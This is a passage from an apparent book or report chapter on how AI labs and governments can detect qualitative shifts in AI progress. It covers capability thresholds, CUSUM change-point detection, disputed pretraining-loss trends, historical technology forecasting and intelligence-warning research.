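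A capability threshold is an ability named in advance whose appearance in a model is meant to trigger a set response. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds into their safety policies. A threshold can help counter bias because it stays fixed while the staff's sense of what is normal shifts, and because whoever raises the alarm doesn't have to argue that this time is different. It doesn't cover abilities that nobody thought to name.

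Thresholds have changed what labs do. OpenAI raised its ratings in all three areas that AI Digest had asked forecasters about. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone with basic training who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon. It had not shown that the model could do this. Asking whether staff can rule out a danger, rather than whether they can prove it, suits gradual change because nobody has to identify the day the model crossed the threshold.

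But the method needs tests that can rule something out. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's automated tests of whether a model could do AI research by itself. Anthropic wrote in the system card, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, that it had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools.

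That is weak evidence. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them almost one time in five (0.9 to the power of 16 is 0.19). The 16 also used the models daily, and their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Given METR's trial, a lab should be wary of basing an important decision on answers like these.

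Labs have also changed the safety rules they set for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, saying it could manage the risk through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. Days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that was about to apply, so that it no longer covered threats from some of its own employees. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the timing. When Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, it said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, and it dropped an earlier promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

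Labs have a fair case for revising their thresholds, because people set many of them before any model came close, and some were bound to be wrong. But if a lab revises a threshold just when the old one would have constrained it, outsiders can't tell whether the lab is correcting a mistake or avoiding the constraint. A lab could avoid this suspicion by revising thresholds on fixed dates and judging any model already in training by the old ones.

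Missing thresholds matter as much as thresholds that labs change. Anthropic noted in its 2025 system cards that its policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability, the same ability that led it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. There is no controlled evidence that thresholds make a lab notice anything sooner.

### A running total of surprises

Most thresholds mark a level, so they don't show that progress has sped up. Change-point detection, the name for statistical methods of deciding when a series has left its old trend, deals with pace. One of the simplest methods is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories:

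S = max(0, previous S + observation − expected value − slack)

S is a running total of surprises. Each period, the user adds the amount by which the observed value exceeded the expected value, then subtracts a small allowance for noise. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. When S passes a limit chosen beforehand, the alarm goes off.

Suppose a lab's models have been gaining 2 points a month on an internal index, usually give or take about 1 point. The lab sets the slack at 0.5 and the limit at 4. In the invented figures below, the true pace rises after month 4.

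| Month | Gain in points | S, always expecting 2 points | S, expecting the average of the last three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | – |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 4.2 (alarm) | 0.5 |

In month 7, for example, S is 1.0 + 3.9 − 2 − 0.5, or 2.4. No single month is 2 points above expectation, so a manager who judged each result separately could dismiss all of them as noise. The rule detects the change because it adds up the excess from each month. Without the restart at zero, the quiet early months would have left S at −1.9, and the rule would not have raised an alarm by month 9.

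In the last column, the lab keeps updating the expected value, so S never rises above 1.2 even though the gains are the same. The lab can prevent this shifting baseline by writing down the expected value and changing it only after an open decision.

A lower limit catches a rise sooner but gives more false alarms. If monthly gains vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 1 point, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm about once in 28 years and takes about eight months to catch a rise from 2 points to 3. A limit of 2 catches the rise in four or five months but gives a false alarm about every three years. A false alarm takes up a few meetings at a lab, so the lower limit seems better. Setting the slack and the limit in advance also forces people to think about how noisy their measurements are, something Massey and Wu's volunteers in Chicago did too little.

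Engineers have used CUSUM for decades, but there seems to be no published trial of it as a warning system for AI progress. It would face problems there that it doesn't face in factories. New models arrive irregularly, test makers change their tests, and gains shrink as scores near a test's ceiling, so the running total S would stay at zero just when it was needed.

### Whether OpenAI's trend broke in 2026

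A real case came in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen, here OpenAI's own code. Perplexity is roughly how many equally likely options the model is choosing between for each next piece of text, and the loss is its logarithm.

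Two days later METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The researchers fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of 13 models and estimated the meeting point from the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

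Two lines will always fit 13 points at least as well as one does, so a better fit alone can't show that the trend changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) uses a stricter test. The researchers compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with a break and several that accelerate smoothly. They fitted each curve to the early AI models only, checked how well it predicted the later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. A curve that merely fit noise would predict badly. They also tested whether leaving out a single model would change which curve did best.

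Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures. The best predictions usually came from fitting one trend to older models and another to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI published this about a year and a half after the break. Many people had suspected a change earlier, but the careful method requires data from after the break, which take time to arrive.

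There are doubts about how OpenAI measured its loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and used only a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz also notes that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worried that the curve's shape was an artefact, but thinks it probably isn't.

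A stronger objection is that the break is real but has a different cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs bigger, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up improvements at once. Mowshowitz's reading of the graph supports the first part, since GPT-5.2 was barely better at pretraining than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. A long flat stretch makes the improvement that follows look steep. Extending METR's lines to November 2026 and averaging the whole improvement since 2022 gives a fall in loss of about 0.045 a year, which is twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one. Catching up ends when the backlog is gone, but a speed-up caused by AI doing the research might continue, so the two explanations lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

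Other series could help to decide. According to Techkoll, two broad indexes of what models can do, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break at the same time. METR suggests this is because models also differ in how well they use long answers, which can improve without any change in the loss. By contrast, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A lab that watched only its loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, the largest shift of 2024.

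Companies can also go through the same shift at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Someone who took the second speed-up for a new acceleration of the whole field might be counting one change twice.

Pachocki wanted labs to use the loss as a shared capability threshold, with each agreeing not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss alone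 would give labs a reason to put more effort into that stage.

### Keeping the old models

Most of these difficulties shrink if a lab can compare its old and new models side by side. If it keeps old models running and saves their outputs on a fixed set of tasks, it can recreate the instant swap that made changes easy to spot in the change-blindness experiments.

A blind test would then show staff unlabeled answers to the same task from last year's model and today's, in random order. Before seeing them, the staff would write down what share of the tasks they think last year's model could do. If they guess 60% and the old model manages 20%, that is direct evidence that they have adapted and forgotten how limited it was. Old models could also make METR's trial design workable again, because programmers who refuse to work without any AI might agree to use the previous model on a random half of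 their tasks. Blind comparison is routine in medicine and in rating chatbots, but nobody seems to have tested whether it corrects how a lab judges its own progress.

The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview shows why comparisons between models need a common measure. Anthropic described the model as a leap in hacking ability, while sceptics said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence and combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

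Two things had confused earlier comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Some testers had used the earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Models were also scoring near the maximum on many of the tests, so the gap became obvious only when newer, harder tests appeared. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has been building harder hacking tests since 2023, also judged Mythos Preview a "step up" in its own evaluation.

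The index mostly measures exploiting a known weakness in software. Finding weaknesses is a separate skill, and Epoch AI concluded that nobody could say how much better Mythos Preview was at it on a fixed budget. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in April and May 2026 were 2.4 and 3.6 times their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Settling the question would require giving an older model the same budget and the same code.

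In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model was on trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break. He and Epoch AI disagree mainly about what the trend should include. Both agree that the model could do something new and dangerous, which was what Anthropic had to decide about.

Outside reviewers see only what a lab shows them, so access makes a large difference. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Tom Davidson, who studies this question, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the speed-up was much larger than he had realised or expected. If METR's assessment is right, even a specialist following the public evidence had underestimated a change already under way inside the company.

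## How governments could notice a qualitative shift

Governments have less access to the newest AI models than the companies that build them, but unlike outside researchers, they can require a company to hand over information. They are also responsible for people who never chose to use the technology, so they have good reason to spot a shift before it affects the public. In the 1930s the United States tried to spot such shifts early in every important technology at once.

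### Thirteen inventions to watch

In the summer of 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt took *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a 450,000-word report, on a weekend cruise, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. The sociologist William Ogburn had directed the report for the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) calls it the first exercise in technological forecasting in the United States.

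Ogburn cared more about predicting the social effects of existing inventions than about predicting new ones, and he thought this was possible because inventions spread slowly. According to *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper article about the report, 19 useful inventions from 1888 to 1913 took an average of 24 years to get from the first patent or working model to practical use, another 14 to reach commercial success and 12 more to reach important use, or 50 years in all. A government that studied existing inventions would therefore have decades to prepare. Ogburn also argued that different inventions often push society in the same direction. For example, cars, trailers and cheap long-distance calls would all let people live further from work, so a planner could expect cities to spread without knowing which of the three would matter most.

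The committee recommended studying 13 inventions at once. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) lists them, including the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, television, automobile trailers, gasoline made from coal, and crops grown in tanks of nutrient solution. Most of the 13 spread widely within 25 years. Gasoline from coal and crops in tanks stayed marginal in the United States, and fax machines, also on the list, became common only in the 1980s. By 1947, Ogburn himself had doubts about fax, pointing out in an article quoted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* that a faxed newspaper would have to compete with a cheap printed one.

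Some of the social forecasts were impressive. The committee asked whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus workers into northern and western cities, and warned that the effect on Black Americans could be catastrophic. By about 1970 machines picked nearly all American cotton, and millions of Black southerners had moved away, though many had left for wartime jobs before the machines arrived. Other forecasters of the period did worse. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This lower accuracy is a problem for Ogburn's method, which concentrated on effects.

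The laser physicist Charles Townes read a 1937 report to Roosevelt by a group of experts, evidently this one, and noticed mainly what they had left out. In his lecture *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences* (Townes, 1993), he lists antibiotics, nuclear energy, jet aircraft, rockets, radar, the transistor, the computer and the laser. He made the list with hindsight and thought few people at the time would have written a better report.

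His examples show that the committee missed some existing research and that other discoveries had not yet been made. Alexander Fleming had published his work on penicillin about eight years before the report, so the committee could have noticed it. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology were already working on rockets, but science fiction had made the subject so disreputable that they warned their students not to talk about it. Nobody could have noticed nuclear fission, because chemists discovered it in 1938, after the report. Fission was also an exception to the rule that governments have decades to prepare, since less than seven years passed between its discovery and the bombing of Hiroshima.

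A single survey of existing inventions could not have identified fission, but ongoing monitoring might have done so within months. The committee asked for a permanent planning board. Roosevelt set one up in 1939, and Congress cut off its funding four years later.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress tried again in 1972, this time creating the Office of Technology Assessment for its own use. The office's job was to provide "early indications" of the good and bad effects of technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). By 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million, and it produced around 50 publications a year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). Six senators and six representatives oversaw it, with equal numbers from each party.

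That balance did not protect the office. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes their Senate policy committee, which argued that another congressional agency could probably take over many of the office's duties. The Senate rejected an attempt to save the office by 54 votes to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). Five senators switching sides would have reversed the result. The office closed in September 1995. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* describes political symbolism as by far the main reason for the closure, though some members also suspected the office of bias. Congress later gave some of the work to its auditors, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments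 between 2002 and 2019, according to John Sargent's history for the Congressional Research Service.

The office mostly studied questions congressional committees sent to it, so it was better placed to explain a technology Congress had already noticed than to alert Congress to one it hadn't.

### Picking out the signal

Intelligence agencies have long studied why governments miss warnings. The classic study is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one in which Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to report the locations of ships in Pearl Harbor by area. But Tokyo was asking about other ports too, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia, which Japan also attacked. Wohlstetter called the clues to the real danger "signals" and the competing clues "noise". She concluded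 that the Americans had enough relevant information but missed the warning because they had far too much irrelevant information.

She also observed that signals look clear once people know what they meant. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that hindsight bias leads critics to judge analysts too harshly after a missed warning.

AI produces a great deal of noise, because companies announce record scores almost every month. Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that a qualitative shift has just happened. A shift would produce a record score 90% of the time, and an ordinary month produces one 30% of the time. After a record, the chance of a shift is:

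0.02 × 0.9 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) = about 6%

Officials who dismissed the record would nearly always be right. Suppose a government laboratory then runs its own test, which models pass 80% of the time after a shift but only 10% of the time otherwise. If the model passes, and the two results are independent, the chance of a shift rises to about 33%. Because models rarely pass this test in ordinary months, officials can learn more from it than from many press releases.

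### Why newcomers may see it first

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) explains why people can misread a signal they are looking straight at. His chapter *Perception* uses a series of drawings in which a man changes almost imperceptibly into a woman. Someone who sees only a middle drawing is equally likely to see a man or a woman. People who have followed the series from the beginning keep seeing a man long after a newcomer would see a woman.

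The volunteers in the change-blindness experiments failed to find a change, whereas Heuer's viewers see every drawing clearly but interpret each one to fit what they already believe. An official who has followed chatbots since 2022 may likewise interpret each new model's abilities as slightly better autocomplete.

Starting early can make this worse. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people blurred pictures that slowly came into focus. The blurrier the picture was at the start, the longer people took to recognise it, apparently because they had trouble giving up their first wrong guesses. Intelligence analysts are usually in a similar position. Another of Heuer's chapters, *Keeping an Open Mind*, explains that they work on problems while hard information is still incomplete, so they lean on their assumptions.

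Heuer concluded that experts have the most to unlearn when a situation changes fundamentally. His example, in a chapter reprinted in *Thinking About Thinking CIA Guide* (2018), is German reunification. Some specialists on Germany needed prodding from their more generalist supervisors before they accepted that the two states were moving towards it.

This evidence is thin. It consists of drawings and an anecdote, and nobody has counted how often generalists pushed experts into a mistake. The record on AI also points the other way, since specialists underestimated AI by less than generalist superforecasters did in 2022. Newcomers may be good at noticing a change but not at predicting what happens next.

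### Remedies and the evidence for them

Warning analysts write lists of indicators in advance. Cynthia Grabo, whose US government manual on warning analysis was published as *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), wanted analysts to write down in quiet times what an enemy would have to do before attacking. An analyst who has written "if they call up reservists, I will think again" will find it harder to explain away a call-up.

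Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because they think such milestones are hard to define in advance and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI systems have already passed professional exams and achieved top scores on tests that their makers expected to remain challenging for years, and policy hardly changed. A reasonable compromise is to let an indicator force a meeting within, say, two weeks, and let the people there decide what to do.

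Indicators also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues list models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but an earlier chapter reports that a Google model had scored about 85% on it by February 2026. Their trigger about software projects may also have been met, because AI agents had written a C compiler by then. That depends on how much human help the definition allows, and officials should settle this before the next example arrives.

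Fresh reviewers are a natural response to the problem Heuer's drawings illustrate. Once or twice a year, an agency could give the current evidence, without its earlier assessments, to a few competent people from another field and ask what they see. If their description differs sharply from the official one, somebody should explain why. This would take a few days of work. Nobody seems to have tested whether such reviews catch shifts sooner.

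Heuer's best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the evidence, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them, however impressive, doesn't help the analyst choose. The analyst then tries to rule explanations out instead of collecting support for a favourite. For Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, for example, the explanations might be a steady trend, a faster trend, a one-off jump and a faulty measurement. The score fits all four reasonably well, so the analyst would look for evidence that could rule some of them out.

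Tests of this method have been disappointing. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner et al., 2008) found that it reduced people's tendency to favour their first theory, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each person's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across people cut the average error by 61%. The method may still help an agency by leaving a written record of what it considered, but the agency should not expect more accurate probabilities.

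### When to act on a weak signal

A government that waits until it is sure will usually be late, and one that reacts to every record score will soon lose its audience. Weather forecasters and economists use a simple rule for this. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L, the loss that acting would have prevented, with probability p. On average, then, acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or:

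p > C ÷ L

Suppose a health ministry fears that AI models can now break into hospital computers unaided. Repairing the weak systems this year would cost £200 million and would prevent £5 billion of damage if the fear is right. The repairs are therefore worth making if the chance of a shift is above 200 ÷ 5,000, or 4%. The single record score in the earlier example implied a 6% chance, which is enough to justify the repairs even though about sixteen out of seventeen such alarms would be false.

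| Version of the decision | Cost | Loss prevented | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair all hospitals | £200 million | £5 billion | 4% |
| The same, but repairs stop only a fifth of the damage | £200 million | £1 billion | 20% |
| Repair only the most exposed hospitals | £10 million | £1 billion | 1% |

The rule assumes that the probability is well calibrated, the cost and the loss can be put in the same units, and officials have to decide now. If repairs next month would work just as well, waiting for the government laboratory's test would usually save the £200 million. The rule also assumes that a false alarm costs nothing beyond C, which is rarely true. If each false alarm also did £300 million of harm by making people ignore the next warning, the threshold for repairing all the hospitals would be (200 + 300) ÷ (5,000 + 300), or 9.4%. The record score alone would then no longer justify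 the repairs, but combined with the test it would.

The rule is hard to apply when the possible loss is very large. With L at £100 trillion, the threshold for the £200 million programme falls to one in 500,000, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely. Sarma and colleagues warn that such reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution. They add that the harm from overreacting is easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that a bad regulation prevented. They would rather base security measures on what models can demonstrably do and job programmes on what happens to jobs. But they acknowledge that retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance take years to build, so a government that waits for layoffs before starting will have nothing ready.

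### What governments measure now

Several governments have rebuilt some of what the Office of Technology Assessment did, with a narrower focus. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading companies, often before release, and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The institute reported that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. These tests help governments notice change because the institute compares old and new models on the same scale and doesn't depend on what companies choose to announce.

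The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 countries, summarises the research for policymakers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and by that autumn its writers had decided that annual reports were too slow and began publishing shorter updates between editions. Sarma and colleagues argue that government assessments in general are also too slow, and recommend watching several indicators continuously, as financial traders do.

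The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, took a more patient approach. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas, such as language, problem solving and handling objects, with 5 meaning full human equivalence. The scale is easy for ministers to understand. But the first ratings, mostly 2s and 3s, described AI as it stood in late 2024, so they were already more than six months old when published. Stronger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, had arrived in between. The five broad levels will also hide a lot of progress, because a system can improve greatly while staying at level 3.

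Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Because a company knows this figure before the model exists, it can warn regulators before anyone has tested the model.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways, however. Negotiators agreed on this one in December 2023. First, Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds a year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that just reached the threshold in 2023 would need 10^25 ÷ 3^3 operations three years later, or about 4 × 10^23, far below the threshold. Second, spending has grown, so the threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models. Epoch AI counted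 more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. The threshold also excludes the computing a model uses to answer questions, which gives reasoning models much of their ability.

The law allows for some of this. The Commission can change the number, and can designate a model below it on other grounds. It could also publish a new figure every year by a formula, for example by dividing last year's threshold by three to keep pace with better methods. That would keep capable models inside the rules but would catch many more small developers every year, so officials would still need tests to decide which of those models matter. (AI labs' own thresholds, which name abilities instead of quantities, age more slowly but are harder to check.)

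### Incidents and inspectors

By the end of 2026 politicians and company leaders were asking for more direct sources of information. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement on disclosing risks and incidents and on independent checks. Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a law requiring outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic would find it easier to afford such rules than a new competitor would.

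Evaluators inside a lab have a large advantage over any index for noticing a shift. They can see a model months before the public does, and they can ask how much of the lab's own research AI is doing, which is the indicator Sarma and colleagues consider most relevant to sudden gains. But evaluators who work in the same lab for years would see every step, so they could be slow to notice a gradual change, as viewers of Heuer's drawings are. Rotating them every year or so would help, though they would leave just as they were learning their way around.

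Incident reports can help regulators find uses and failures that nobody thought to put on a list. But raw counts can mislead. If reported incidents double in a year while use of the models triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third. If the law starts requiring reports halfway through the year, the count will jump even if the models haven't changed. A regulator therefore needs to track use as well as incidents, and to keep its definition of an incident fixed long enough to compare one year with the next. It should also read the individual reports, because the first case of something new will barely change the total.
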